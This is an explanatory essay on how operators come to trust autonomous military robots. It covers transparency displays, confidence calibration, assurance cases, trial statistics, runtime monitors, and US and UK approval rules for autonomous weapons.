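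*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), written for the US Army Research Laboratory, defines transparency as how well an interface lets an operator understand a machine's intent, performance, future plans and reasoning. Chen and colleagues did not expect transparency always to raise trust, since a display may reveal that a robot is unreliable.

### What a robot can show its operator

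Chen and colleagues based their transparency model on Endsley's 1995 theory of situation awareness, in which people keep track of changing surroundings by noticing what is there, working out what it means, and predicting what will happen next. The model has three matching levels of information about the machine. Army projects that used the model include the Autonomous Squad Member, a robotic mule that accompanies foot soldiers in a simulated environment.

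At level 1, the display shows what the robot is doing, what its goal is and what it proposes to do next. For example, it might show that the mule will return to base by the eastern track. A soldier who expected the mule to go to the next observation point can then notice the misunderstanding before it sets off.

Level 2 gives the reasons, including the constraints the robot took into account. The mule might show that it is prioritizing speed, or that the western track is impassable. Lines on a map work well for obstacles like this but badly for more abstract constraints. For an operator choosing among several vehicles, the designers Kilgore and Voshell proposed larger icons for vehicles that would arrive sooner, with each icon's opacity showing how well the vehicle suits the task. The operator can then see at a glance why the software did not choose the nearest vehicle, which may lack the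 right equipment.

Level 3 covers the robot's predictions, such as how much extra fuel the faster route will use and how likely the plan is to succeed, and how uncertain those predictions are. An operator does not always need all three levels. Chen and colleagues suggest that when time is short, the proposed action and its likely outcome may be enough.

A robot's confidence is difficult to display because people tend to misread probabilities, especially very high and very low ones. A rise in reliability from 95% to 99% looks small, but it cuts failures from 5 in 100 to 1 in 100. If a weapon's errors do great harm, that difference could determine whether anyone should use it. Chen and colleagues recommend considering ranges and graphics instead of single numbers, and training users to interpret them. They cite a 2013 study of automated air traffic control in which drawing the uncertainty around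 an aircraft's speed and heading helped people more than showing a single probability.

They also advise developers to state a mission's chance of success rather than its chance of failure, because people take more risks when a choice is described in terms of losses. This advice is more doubtful, because an 80% chance of success and a 20% chance of failure are the same forecast, and the developer's choice of wording influences whether the crew sends the robot. Showing both figures would leave more of that decision to the crew.

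A robot can also warn that it can no longer handle its situation. In the plans for the mule, the display would show what information the robot was missing. Israelsen (2017), in *I can assure you [...] that it's going to be all right*, describes an unmanned ground vehicle trying to leave a road network while a pursuer hunts for it. The vehicle could report its chance of escape under a given plan, or report that the mission is not going as expected. The warning can be useful even if the estimate was wrong. Suppose the vehicle predicted that it would reach a bridge in ten minutes without meeting anyone, but after twenty minutes it has had to turn back twice. It can warn the operator that its prediction has failed without identifying the cause.

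### Purpose, teamwork and timing

Much of what an operator needs to know about a robot doesn't change from one minute to the next. Lyons and colleagues use a wider list of six transparency facets, which Lyons drew up in 2013. They make no recommendations for one of the six, the state of the human. The table gives the other five.

| Facet | What people need to know | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intention | The robot's purpose, priorities and way of dealing with people | Whether it will accept a slower mission to reduce danger |
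| Task | Its progress, its mistakes and what it can do in this situation | A satnav that announces it is recalculating the route |
| Analytic | How it reaches its answers and why it may err | Which sensor readings lead it to label an object a bomb |
| Environment | What it has registered about its surroundings, and how they limit it | Bad weather, damage, or a weak satellite link |
| Teamwork | Which jobs belong to the robot and which to people | When control will pass back to the operator |

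Lyons and colleagues suggest explaining the robot's inner workings mainly in training, because such detail can overload a busy operator or confuse a novice. Information about the robot's surroundings, however, has to arrive as conditions change. They also suggest that designers and testers should be able to trace the robot's behaviour back to its code, while users need an interface that they can understand without seeing the code and that makes clear why errors happen.

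The timing of a message can affect trust as much as its content. Lyons and colleagues describe an experiment by Robinette, Howard and Wagner in which a robot guided people to a meeting room in a virtual building. When an emergency then broke out, the robot offered to lead them to an exit. Earlier studies had shown that people tended to refuse if the robot had made navigation errors on the way to the room. An explanation or apology made no difference when the robot gave it straight after the mistake, but the same words restored trust completely when the robot gave them just before people decided whether to follow it.

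The robot was no better at finding its way when it apologized late than when it apologized early. Developers can therefore raise trust by choosing when a message appears, without giving people more reason to rely on the machine. Language models increase this risk because they can produce a fluent explanation for almost any error, and that explanation may not give the real cause.

### What the experiments show

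In an experiment reported in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado et al., 2016), participants directed several kinds of unmanned vehicle through a computer interface. For each mission, a software agent recommended a first-choice and a second-choice plan. Each participant completed eight missions at each of three levels of transparency. In every set of eight, the agent was wrong three times because of outside information, such as intelligence or the commander's intent.

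Participants performed better, trusted the agent more and found it more usable as transparency increased, with no rise in workload or response time. Earlier research had found that transparency improved performance but also increased workload and slowed responses, so the result was encouraging for designers of displays for busy operators.

The agent was right on five of eight missions at all three levels of transparency, so more accurate advice does not explain the rise in trust. If people were judging only the accuracy of its advice, their trust cannot have been equally well calibrated at every level.

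They may reasonably have been judging how well people could work with the agent. *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy* (Tate, 2021), written at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a US research organisation, counts a system as trustworthy only if the people meant to work with it will dependably use it correctly. By that standard, a better display can make the same software more trustworthy, because its users catch more of its mistakes. The better performance in the experiment fits this reading, since an operator who can see what the agent took into account can more easily notice that it left out the commander's intent.

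An operator who catches a bad plan still has to choose a better one. Chen and colleagues list a separate kind of error in which the operator rightly overrides the machine but replaces its plan with another bad one. A display that reveals the flaw in a route doesn't necessarily help the operator find a better route.

Transparency also helped in most other tests of interfaces built on the model by Chen and colleagues. *Human-Autonomy Teaming and Agent Transparency* (2016) reports user tests of two such interfaces, one for the robotic mule and one for managing a team of different vehicles. As transparency increased, the human-machine teams performed better and people calibrated their trust more appropriately.

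The findings on displaying uncertainty are less consistent. *Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021) describes studies of the mule in which people understood the robot best when it displayed its intent, reasoning and likely outcome. Adding information about uncertainty did not raise their trust further. The two studies in *Effects of Agent Transparency on Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017) had a similar result. But the Australian defence research organisation DST Group also describes work in which trust rose only when the display included uncertainty. It found conflicting results on usability too. Participants in the experiment by Mercado and colleagues rated the agent as more usable when it displayed its reasoning and uncertainty, while in a 2016 study by Stowers and colleagues, adding uncertainty lowered the ratings.

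A display can be more useful even when people rate it lower. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016), an evaluation of an interface for managing unmanned vehicles, usability appeared to fall when the interface showed uncertainty, but operators performed better and relied more on key parts of it. A developer who chose between displays by asking people which they preferred might have dropped the more useful one. A display of uncertainty is meant to reveal weaknesses, so it can also succeed without raising trust. It succeeds if people hold back more often when the machine is wrong.

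A simpler approach is to tell people how reliable the machine is. Chen and colleagues cite a 2009 study by Neyedli and colleagues in which people relied on an aid more appropriately when its interface showed how reliable it was. Lyons and colleagues cite *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System* (Wang, Jamieson and Hollands, 2009) among the evidence that disclosing reliability affects how people calibrate their trust. The benefit probably depends on which figure the developer discloses. An aid that is right 90% of the time overall might be right almost every time it identifies a friend but much less often when it reports an unknown vehicle. A soldier deciding whether to fire at an unknown vehicle needs to know how often the aid's "unknown" reports are right.

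Developers can also explain why a machine makes mistakes. Lyons and colleagues cite experiments by Dzindolet and colleagues (2003) and by Kim and Hinds (2006) as evidence that such explanations affect trust calibration too. If soldiers learn that a detector confuses shadows with people, they can check its reports more carefully at dusk. But they might instead excuse all its errors as understandable, which would raise their trust without helping them tell good reports from bad ones.

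### Checking a robot's confidence against outcomes

All these displays depend on the robot's estimates being accurate. To check a confidence score, developers group a robot's past predictions by reported confidence and count how many in each group were correct. The score is well calibrated if about 90% of the predictions made at 90% confidence were correct, about 70% of those made at 70%, and so on.

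Suppose a minehunting vehicle flags 200 objects on a stretch of flat sand, and divers inspect them all. The vehicle then searches a rocky strait of the same size, with the same number of mines but six times as many harmless objects that look like mines on sonar.

| Confidence that the object is a mine | Mines among objects flagged over sand | Mines among objects flagged in the rocky strait |
|---|---|---|
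| 90% | 90 of 100 (90%) | 90 of 150 (60%) |
| 70% | 35 of 50 (70%) | 35 of 125 (28%) |
| 50% | 25 of 50 (50%) | 25 of 175 (14%) |

The score is perfectly calibrated over sand, but in the strait it is too high by an average of about 36 percentage points, even though the software and sonar work exactly as before. Among objects that the vehicle scores at 90%, there are nine mines for every harmless object over sand, but nine mines for every six harmless objects in the strait. The images look the same, so the vehicle still reports 90% in the strait, although only 60% of these objects are mines.

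Like an operator's trust, a score needs resolution as well as calibration. Of the 200 objects flagged over sand, 150 were mines, so a vehicle that reported 75% for every object would also be perfectly calibrated there, but its crew could not use the scores to decide which objects to inspect first.

Objects absent from the training data cause another kind of failure. Software trained to sort objects into mines, rocks and wreckage typically divides all its confidence among those three classes. Unless the developer gives it a way to output "none of these", it may label an oil drum that wasn't in its training data a mine with 95% confidence.

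Konaev and colleagues describe how one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a woman in Arizona in 2018. Investigators found that its software recognized pedestrians very accurately in simulations but handled unexpected behavior poorly, such as people crossing outside a crosswalk or walking beside a bicycle. In war, an enemy can also create unfamiliar cases on purpose, as people have done by putting tape on stop signs.

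Developers can add a separate check that compares incoming data with the training data and warns the crew when the difference exceeds a threshold the developers choose. A low threshold will produce frequent false alarms, which crews may learn to ignore, but raising it will cause the check to miss some of the cases it was meant to catch.

Even a good check like this could fail in the rocky strait, because each sonar image resembles images from the training data. The change would show up only over many images, with the vehicle flagging 450 objects in the strait compared with 200 over an equal area of sand. A developer could set an alarm for such a jump, or have divers inspect a sample of the flagged objects before anyone relies on the scores. Either way, the crew needs to know that the 90% figure comes from trials over sand.

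### What developers and users say they need

For *Trust equals less death*, Salehi Fathabadi and Leonard (2024) interviewed ten people in UK defence and security for about an hour each. The interviewees included a designer of autonomous submarines, a helicopter pilot, specialists in how people work with machines, and the head of innovation for counter-terrorism policing. The title comes from an army major's account of why trust matters.

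Some interviewees described trust as handing over control completely. Others said it grew or shrank as they worked with a system, and some trusted a machine only as far as they could understand it and take over. They wanted repeated testing, feedback they could understand and a way to override the system. The pilot wanted to know how a machine fails, especially whether its performance declines gradually. Warning of a gradual decline would give him time to take over, but a sudden failure might not.

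An engineer and regulator with 23 years in the air force said that many operators do not understand probabilities or graphs, and that his colleagues were working on more meaningful visual indicators. His account supports Chen and colleagues' advice to consider alternatives to bare numbers. It also means that a well-calibrated score can still mislead an operator who misreads it.

In interviews, the regulator and an engineer who works with underwater vehicles disagreed about predictability. The regulator wanted users to trust that a system will achieve the intended result, without expecting to predict exactly what it will do. If it fails, they should be able to find out why. The engineer said he trusts a vehicle more when it does exactly the same thing in the same conditions, and less when it varies even slightly. A vehicle that adapts its route to the current will vary in this way, so he could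 trust it less because it is doing its job well. A display that explains the change of route might prevent that.

The same engineer admitted to trusting his vehicles more than he should. After many years of working with them, he said, "I still treat them like if they were a dog". He knows how a vehicle is programmed, but he still expects it to show some basic intuition once it is in the water and has to keep correcting himself. His account shows that technical knowledge does not always protect developers from overtrust, but not how common the problem is.

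However, Lyons and colleagues cite several studies in which experts judged the trustworthiness of autonomous systems better than novices did. Developers have this advantage when they understand how the machine works and have seen it tested. It helps them much less with conditions they never thought to test, or with users who behave differently from those in their trials.

Tate gives the example of software for interpreting medical images, which helped doctors find cancers in controlled experiments but raised costs without improving detection in ordinary clinical use. In some cases, patients did worse. Researchers have attributed the difference to people behaving differently when they know they are in an experiment. Developers of a military robot could similarly overestimate its benefits if they test it with attentive volunteers and then give it to tired soldiers.

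Developers also have commercial reasons to be optimistic. Tate points out that a vendor needs to be confident of making a profit at an acceptable risk of liability, which is different from whether the system is safe enough for a regulator. A company that reports a robot's failures in woodland may lose the contract to one that never tested there. Buyers therefore have reason to set the test conditions themselves and to demand all the results.

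In Salehi Fathabadi and Leonard's interviews, discussion of responsibility focused on users, with little about how to hold developers responsible. They report that senior officers, who answer for the consequences of failure, were especially unwilling to accept errors in military systems that they might tolerate in other software. Konaev and colleagues come closer to the problem of developer responsibility when they discuss the US Defense Department's ethical principles for AI, which call for transparent and auditable methods and data sources. With records of these methods and sources, an investigator could find out whether a developer knew about a weakness and failed to report it, but the records would not settle who should pay for the harm or lose their job.

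These ten interviews cannot show how common any of these views are. A research director at the partner organisation helped to recruit the participants, and the study recorded what people said about trust, not how they used their machines. The study is most useful for finding problems that a questionnaire about overall trust would miss, such as the engineer's habit of expecting intuition from a machine.

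### Whether design can build trust in

Trust is a state of the person who relies on a machine, and it depends on that person's needs, knowledge and experience as well as on how the machine works. A developer therefore can't build it into an autonomous system as a maker can build durability into a coat or accuracy into a watch. Tate calls it a mistake to speak of "building trust in" to such systems, as military planners and technology companies often do.

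Commanders, operators, Congress and the public need different evidence before they trust the same robot, so Tate also rejects the idea that transparency shows everyone the same truth. An explanation that helps an operator in the field may not help a regulator.

He illustrates the difference with an example from aviation. When American Airlines brought the Boeing 737 Max back into service, it publicized that the company's president, the captain's wife and the first officer's mother were on the first flight. This may have reassured passengers, but it gave regulators no evidence about whether the aircraft was safe.

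Tate adds that no existing method lets designers create the right trust in advance. They often have to involve customers and users in finding out, by trial and error, how people should work with a system and what it should show them. He would replace talk of built-in trust with assurance cases, which are explicit arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is trustworthy enough for a stated use.

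The works he criticizes include one by Konaev and colleagues, who describe research that tries to build trust into systems through features such as transparency and reliability. Their own position is closer to his than this description suggests. They call such features necessary but not sufficient, and quote a 2017 Center for Naval Analyses report that denies trust is "an innate trait of the system".

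The strongest reason to consider trust during design is that operators need to know what a robot would do in situations that have not yet happened. In a convoy where soldiers drive only some of the trucks, for example, a driver needs to know what an unmanned truck will do if it meets an obstacle. The software must be able to predict what the truck would do and express this in terms the driver understands. Developers have to plan for this from the start, because adding a screen later won't help if the software can't produce the answer.

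Tate accepts much of this. He says that later changes to training or interfaces generally cannot solve problems in how people and machines work together, because the machine's side of that work is built into its hardware and software. He also considers explanations useful when they lead people to rely on a system more appropriately. But he objects to the claim that good design guarantees the right trust.

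The two positions are compatible if design sets the limit on how well people can calibrate their trust, and training and experience determine how close they come to it. Even a well-trained driver has to guess whether a truck has lost its position if the truck cannot signal this, and even an excellent warning light helps only if she knows what it means. Developers can test whether drivers understand the display by giving different versions to two groups of the soldiers who will use it, making the truck fail at known moments, and counting how often each group takes over when it should and when it shouldn't.

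## How certifiers turn test evidence into permission to use a system

A developer's trials are of little use to a navy until someone with authority accepts them as grounds for deploying the robot. Tate compares machine learning today to early civil engineering, when it was often easier to build a bridge than to know how much weight it could support. Armed forces in that position can use robots without knowing how trustworthy they are, or limit them to uses for which there is good evidence.

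Tate's test of trustworthiness has three conditions. When used correctly, the system must dependably do its job well and dependably avoid doing undesirable things. The people meant to work with it must also dependably use it correctly. A self-driving car that leaves its driver idle for hours and then needs her to act at once fails the third condition, because people are very bad at monitoring a machine when they have nothing else to do.

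He calls a system assured when the relevant authorities have "sufficient justified confidence" in its trustworthiness to authorize its use in specified contexts. A robot can therefore be trustworthy without being assured if nobody has tested it enough to know. Assurance also depends on who is deciding and what could go wrong. The same test results might justify a trial run in an empty bay but not a search ahead of a troopship.

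### An assurance case for the minehunting vehicle

According to Tate, safety and cybersecurity engineers routinely set out their arguments and evidence in assurance cases, and international standards bodies have adopted these as the preferred way to show that a system is trustworthy.

Suppose a navy wants permission to use the unarmed search vehicle ahead of cargo ships, over flat sand, in weak currents and water 10 to 40 metres deep. Those limits would be the vehicle's operating envelope, the conditions in which testers have shown that it works. The certifier asks for at least one claim under each of Tate's conditions. All the figures in the table are invented.

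| Claim | Evidence | What the evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The vehicle misses fewer than 5% of mines | It found all 60 dummy mines that testers had hidden at different sandy sites | Types of mine the testers did not have |
| It strays from its assigned area on fewer than 1 in 100 sorties | It stayed inside on all 300 test sorties | Jamming, and faults that develop with age |
| Fewer than 1 in 10 crews accept a search during which the vehicle lost its position | Testers triggered this fault without warning for 30 crews, and all 30 repeated the search | Crews who are exhausted, or who have not seen a fault for a year |

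For the test evidence to support the claims, the developer has to explain why dummy mines return the same sonar echo as real ones, and show that the vehicle in the trials ran the software the navy will use. The certifier might also ask who chose where to hide the dummy mines, since a developer could choose easy places.

Laying out the case this way also shows the limits of what should be permitted. The case contains nothing about rocky seabeds, so the certifier can approve the vehicle for sand and refuse it for the rocky strait without deciding whether it is a good vehicle overall. Tate adds that each decision on the way to service needs its own case. The evidence for allowing the vehicle onto a test range will differ from the evidence for certifying it for service.

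### What a series of clean trials can prove

The limits in the table are 95% upper bounds on the failure rate of a vehicle that has completed *n* trials without failing. If the trials are independent and the vehicle fails each one with probability *p*, its chance of completing all *n* without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance drops to 5%. When *p* is small, (1 − *p*)ⁿ is close to e^(−*pn*), which equals 0.05 when *pn* is about 3, so the bound is about 3/*n*. That gives 10% for 30 trials, 5% for 60 and 1% for 300.

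A vehicle whose real failure rate was above the bound would complete all 60 trials without a failure less than 5% of the time. The certifier can therefore rule out such vehicles with reasonable confidence, but the result does not show that the real rate is close to zero. A vehicle that passed all 60 trials might miss one mine in 25 or one in 25,000.

Showing that failures are rare takes far more trials. To show that the vehicle strays on fewer than 1 in 1,000 sorties, the navy would need about 3,000 sorties without a failure, which would take more than four years at two sorties a day. If the vehicle fails once, the total rises to about 4,740. This is because the testers now have to find the failure rate at which the chance of at most one failure drops to 5%, which happens when *pn*, the failure rate times the number of sorties, is about 4.74.

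The test is also hard for good vehicles to pass. A vehicle that strays on average once in 2,000 sorties is twice as good as required, but it has only about a 22% chance of completing 3,000 sorties without a failure. A vehicle would have to be many times better than required to be likely to pass.

Combining several claims lowers the confidence a certifier can have in the whole case. Each bound in the table comes from a method that is wrong up to 5% of the time, so the chance that at least one of the three is wrong could be as high as 15%. A certifier who wants 95% confidence in the whole case needs stricter evidence for each claim.

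### When old trials stop counting

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent, that they represent real use, and that the system stays the same. Testers can easily break the first assumption. If they send the vehicle past the same 60 dummy mines 50 times, they record 3,000 passes but learn very little about how it would handle a mine with a different shape or angle.

An enemy can deliberately break the second assumption. Suppose the vehicle finds every mine except those with a certain rubber coating, and each mine in the trials has a 1 in 5,000 chance of having that coating. The vehicle would still have a better than even chance of finding 3,000 mines in a row. An enemy who learned of the weakness could lay only coated mines, and the vehicle would find none of them. The trials measured the average detection rate for the testers' mix of mines, which the enemy does not have to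 use.

Test results may be a weaker guide to how an AI system will perform in a new environment. Certifiers of ordinary machines often assume that performance between two tested conditions will fall between the two results. At a congressional hearing in September 2026, the military ethicist Joseph Chapa warned that AI based on statistical inference can give substantially different outputs after relatively small changes in its inputs, as Military Times reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026). If so, good results at 10 metres and 40 metres would be weaker evidence of performance at 25 metres than they would be for a pump or a winch.

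A software update breaks the third assumption. Strictly speaking, the count of clean trials returns to zero, because the vehicle with new software is a different system. If the navy updates the vehicle every month and sends it out twice a day, no version completes more than about 60 sorties, and the bound never falls below 5%. Certifiers avoid this by arguing that an update leaves most of the software's behaviour unchanged, so old results still count. This argument is easier to make for a new display menu than for a retrained mine detector, whose output may change for any image.

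Software that learns in service is even harder to certify because it changes without an update. Lyons and colleagues explain that aviation safety rules imply that critical software must always give the same output for the same input. The coding standards for the Joint Strike Fighter, a US combat aircraft, also forbid several ordinary programming techniques, such as routines that call themselves. These restrictions make the software easier to check but allow only the simplest automation.

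Developers' growing use of AI to write software adds to the problem. US Department of Defense rules that took effect in September 2026 treat code from AI tools as unverified, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. A person has to review and approve any AI-generated change that affects safety or security. This review may catch faulty code, but it doesn't replace the trials whose results the change has put in doubt.

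### Ways to manage with fewer trials

Formal verification replaces some trials with mathematical proof. Engineers write down a property, such as "the vehicle never commands a depth below its limit", and prove that the software has it for every possible input, which no number of trials can do. But the proof covers a model of the vehicle, so the guarantee may not hold if the model assumed that sensors work and a depth sensor sticks. Formal verification is also of little help in showing that the vehicle will find mines, which matters most to the ship following behind, because nobody can define exactly what every mine looks like on sonar.

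A developer can run 3,000 simulated sorties overnight and include jamming, broken sensors and other events that would be dangerous at sea. The 3/*n* bound then applies to failures in the simulator. To apply it to failures at sea, the developer has to show that the simulator's results match those at sea, usually by repeating a sample of the simulated sorties with the real vehicle. Simulation is therefore most useful for finding failures, and testers learn more from one simulated failure they can reproduce at sea than from thousands of simulated successes.

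A runtime monitor is a separate, simpler program that watches the robot during use and steps in when the robot breaks a set limit. If the search vehicle leaves its area, for example, its monitor might stop the motors and bring the vehicle to the surface. Lyons and colleagues describe a more ambitious version in which the autonomous system checks its own behaviour against built-in constraints, corrects itself and tells the operator what it is doing.

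A monitor can greatly reduce the number of trials needed. The 300 clean sorties show that the vehicle leaves its area less than once in 100 sorties. Suppose testers also force the vehicle out of its area 30 times, and the monitor stops it every time. The monitor then misses fewer than 1 in 10 such cases. Multiplying the two rates gives fewer than 1 uncorrected failure in 1,000 sorties. This takes 330 trials instead of 3,000, but confidence in the combined figure could be as low as 90%.

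The saving depends on whether the forced failures resemble the real ones. If the vehicle usually strays because it has misjudged its own position, and the monitor uses the same position estimate, the monitor will miss almost every real case despite its perfect test score. A monitor also needs a safe action to take. A search vehicle can surface and wait, but an aircraft can't stop in mid-air, and a defensive weapon that holds fire may let a missile through.

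Certifiers can also give permission in stages. They might first allow the vehicle to search a training area, then real channels with divers checking behind it, and finally real channels without divers. Each stage provides evidence for approving the next, in conditions progressively closer to real use. But a missed mine goes unnoticed until a ship hits it, so a year of sorties without complaints shows very little unless someone searches the same seabed again. Results from a quiet first stage may also poorly predict performance in later stages.

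Readiness levels give officials a common scale for such stages. The best-known scale, which NASA developed for technology in general, runs from 1, for basic principles, to 9, for a system that has worked in real missions. A trust readiness scale would grade the evidence instead of the machine. The developer's own simulations might justify a low level, independent trials with ordinary crews a higher one, and monitored service the highest. The weakness of any such scale is that a single number doesn't show the conditions behind it. The search vehicle could warrant a high level over sand and the lowest among rocks, and a major update might lower its level everywhere, but a commander who sees only "level 7" can't tell which terrain or version of the vehicle that rating covers.

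Lyons and colleagues want training to be part of the test. They borrow the phrase "certifiable trust in autonomous systems" from a 2010 Air Force study, which called the lack of methods for establishing such trust the greatest technological barrier to the benefits of autonomy. They propose that designers first make the system transparent enough for people to verify its goals, reasoning and limits. Operators would then work with it in a range of increasingly difficult scenarios, while evaluators check whether it follows the governing principles in its code. They also mention work at the Institute for Defense Analyses on a kind of licence, in which a system's record of structured learning would count as evidence for certification.

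The proposal's main advantage is that it covers Tate's third condition, which trials of the machine alone leave out. A crew that trains with the search vehicle through lost signals, false alarms and strong currents shows the certifier how people and machine behave together, and learns the vehicle's limits at the same time. The drawback is that the method tests few scenarios. Even if evaluators drew them at random from real operations, a hundred successes would only give an upper bound of 3% on the failure rate, and the evidence is weaker because evaluators choose the scenarios by hand. Developers who know the scenarios can also tune the system to pass them. The crew's confidence after training is evidence only of their trust in the vehicle, which may be too high. Lyons and colleagues do not suggest dropping existing certification requirements, and their method is more convincing as an addition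 to trials than as a replacement for them.

### The American approval route

The main US rules for autonomous weapons are in *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), known as Directive 3000.09, which replaced the November 2012 version. Breaking Defense reported that the new version added a flowchart and a working group to guide officials through the process, but no major new limits on developing such weapons.

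The directive does not apply to unarmed platforms, even autonomous ones, so the navy would approve the minehunting vehicle under its ordinary purchasing and safety procedures. The directive does not apply to mines either, so its application to the smart minefield could depend on whether officials classed the network as mines or as armed vehicles.

Suppose the navy now fits the search vehicle with a small torpedo to sink the unmanned boats that lay mines. If the vehicle chooses its own targets, three senior officials will generally have to approve it before formal development, and a slightly different three before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff sit on both reviews. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment for the second.

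At the first review, the officials examine the design and the plans, checking, for example, that the weapon will break off an attack or request operator input if it cannot finish within the intended time and area, and that the design accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets. At the second review, they look for results. Testers must have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, including possible enemy action. Operators need adequate training and a display they can readily understand, and someone must monitor the weapon for changes in its surroundings or use that could make it fail. Lawyers review the weapon at both stages. Together, these checks cover all three of Tate's conditions.

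The directive exempts four kinds of weapon from senior review, although they still need testing and ordinary approval:

- semi-autonomous weapons, for which an operator selects the targets, if they have no mode in which the department intends them to work autonomously;
- weapons under an operator's supervision that defend bases or crewed platforms against sudden or massed attacks, by engaging equipment and not people;
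- weapons under an operator's supervision that defend deployed unmanned vehicles, again by engaging equipment;
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment.

The armed search vehicle would be exempt from senior review if its operator had to select every boat. The exemption depends on how the department intends to use the weapon, so the same hardware with much of the same software could be exempt in one case and require review in another. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* warns that people often use the terms for different kinds of autonomous weapon interchangeably, which can lead to dangerous oversights when the military deploys the weapons.

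The directive sets no maximum failure rate. Testing must give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon works as expected, and minimizing failures means reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives. An official is responsible for overseeing the development of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. So even if a test team showed that the armed vehicle attacks the wrong boat less than once in 1,000 engagements, the three reviewers would still have to decide whether that rate was acceptable.

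After an update, testers have to confirm that critical safety features still work and examine any new states in which the weapon can operate. The weapon needs a new senior review only if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change so much that the original approval no longer covers it. The directive also requires proof that engineers can reprogram a weapon quickly to correct unintended behaviour. Retesting and quick reprogramming both make sense, but they conflict because every quick correction makes earlier test results weaker evidence of how the weapon will now behave.

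The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior reviews in cases of urgent military need. Congress now requires the department to report each waiver within 30 days, with the reason, a description of the weapon and the waiver's expected duration, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*. The public learns much less, and in 2023 officials repeatedly declined to say which weapons had gone through the review, as DefenseScoop reported in *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*. Without a count of approvals and refusals, the public can't tell whether the review ever blocks a weapon.

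The 2023 directive may soon change. In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days and annual reviews after that. The deadline passed in early September, but on 16 September Military Times still cited the 2023 directive as the policy in force, and by mid-November there was no public sign of a replacement. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the rules should also cover software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike, even if it is not part of any one weapon.

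The Senate Armed Services Committee has approved a bill that would put the existing review into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The bill would also set test criteria and require weapons to keep records of how they selected targets. It was still pending when Greenberg Traurig published its *Defense Readout* (2026) in mid-November.

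### The British rules

Britain's main policy is Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936), whose first part is the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). Unlike the American directive, its scope depends on whether a system uses AI rather than whether it includes a weapon. *Implementing Dependable AI in Defence*, a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, lists robotic and autonomous systems among those the policy covers. A British version of the unarmed search vehicle would therefore come under the policy if it used AI to recognize mines.

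The policy requires the ministry's AI to comply with the law and with five principles. AGORA's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* lists these as human centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. The policy also covers safety, security and assurance throughout a system's life. Every major organisation in the ministry has appointed a senior officer to oversee compliance, according to the UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI*.

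Guidance for suppliers explains what evidence the ministry expects. As Burges Salmon describes it, companies should document the whole system and its environment as well as the performance of the AI model inside it, and should repeat the assurance process rather than complete it once. For the search vehicle, the supplier would have to show more than how accurately the software labels sonar images. It would also have to account for the sonar, the crew and the seabed, and review the evidence when any of them changed.

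Certifiers applying principles of this kind must still decide how many trials are needed to show "reliability" and how much a sailor must know to meet the requirement for "understanding". In *AI Assurance in UK Defence*, Cockburn and Farrow (2026) worked through the policy's requirements to examine the practical problems of applying it.

The British policy appears not to have changed since version 1.1 of November 2024. In its 2025 report, the Ministry of Defence called it the principal policy framework for AI, and The Cove, an Australian Army website, has cited the same version since then. But the pressure for speed has grown. *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026), which the government published in June, says that AI models' capabilities double every four months. If suppliers replace their models about that often, assurance teams will have to repeat their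 cycle several times a year.

### Fewer independent testers

Under Directive 3000.09, the armed services test their own weapons, and a separate office under the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation checks their work. The office approves test plans for major programmes and others under its oversight, and judges whether those weapons have met the standard for realistic testing. It also specifies what further testing a weapon needs after an update. The office is represented on the working group that supports the senior reviews, but its director is not one of the officials who approve the weapon.

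The office has lost much of its capacity. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to cut its staff to 46 people. The Pentagon's fiscal year 2027 budget request then proposed cutting the office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association. The association also reports that the Senate bill would make the office responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work against enemies who adapt.

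These figures describe staff and money, and do not prove that any particular weapon received less testing. The services can run as many trials as before, but they are likely to lose an outsider with the time to check whether the mines were too easy to find or the simulated enemy too passive. The 3/*n* bound depends on the trials being realistic, and a service that wants the weapon has little reason to question whether they were.

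The Senate bill could weaken that separation further. It would create a robotics command with its own authority to conduct operational tests, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The people who will use the weapons know battle conditions better than most testers, but a command created to bring in robots would also judge whether those robots are ready.

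The department's office for responsible AI is also short of people, having filled only 3 of its 10 posts by February 2026. Both senior reviews have to consider whether a weapon's AI is consistent with the department's responsible AI strategy, but by April the department had not completed 29 of the strategy's 64 planned efforts. These figures come from the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, as reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Military Times, 2026).

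### How fast to approve

Waiting for more evidence can also lead to deaths. While the certifier waits for 3,000 clean sorties, the navy keeps sending divers into minefields. Hegseth made the general argument in a speech on 30 September 2026: "The pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it." *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*, in The Straits Times, cites estimates that drones cause about 70% of Russian casualties in Ukraine. If an armed force takes four years to approve a defence against one type of drone, the enemy may have stopped using that drone by then.

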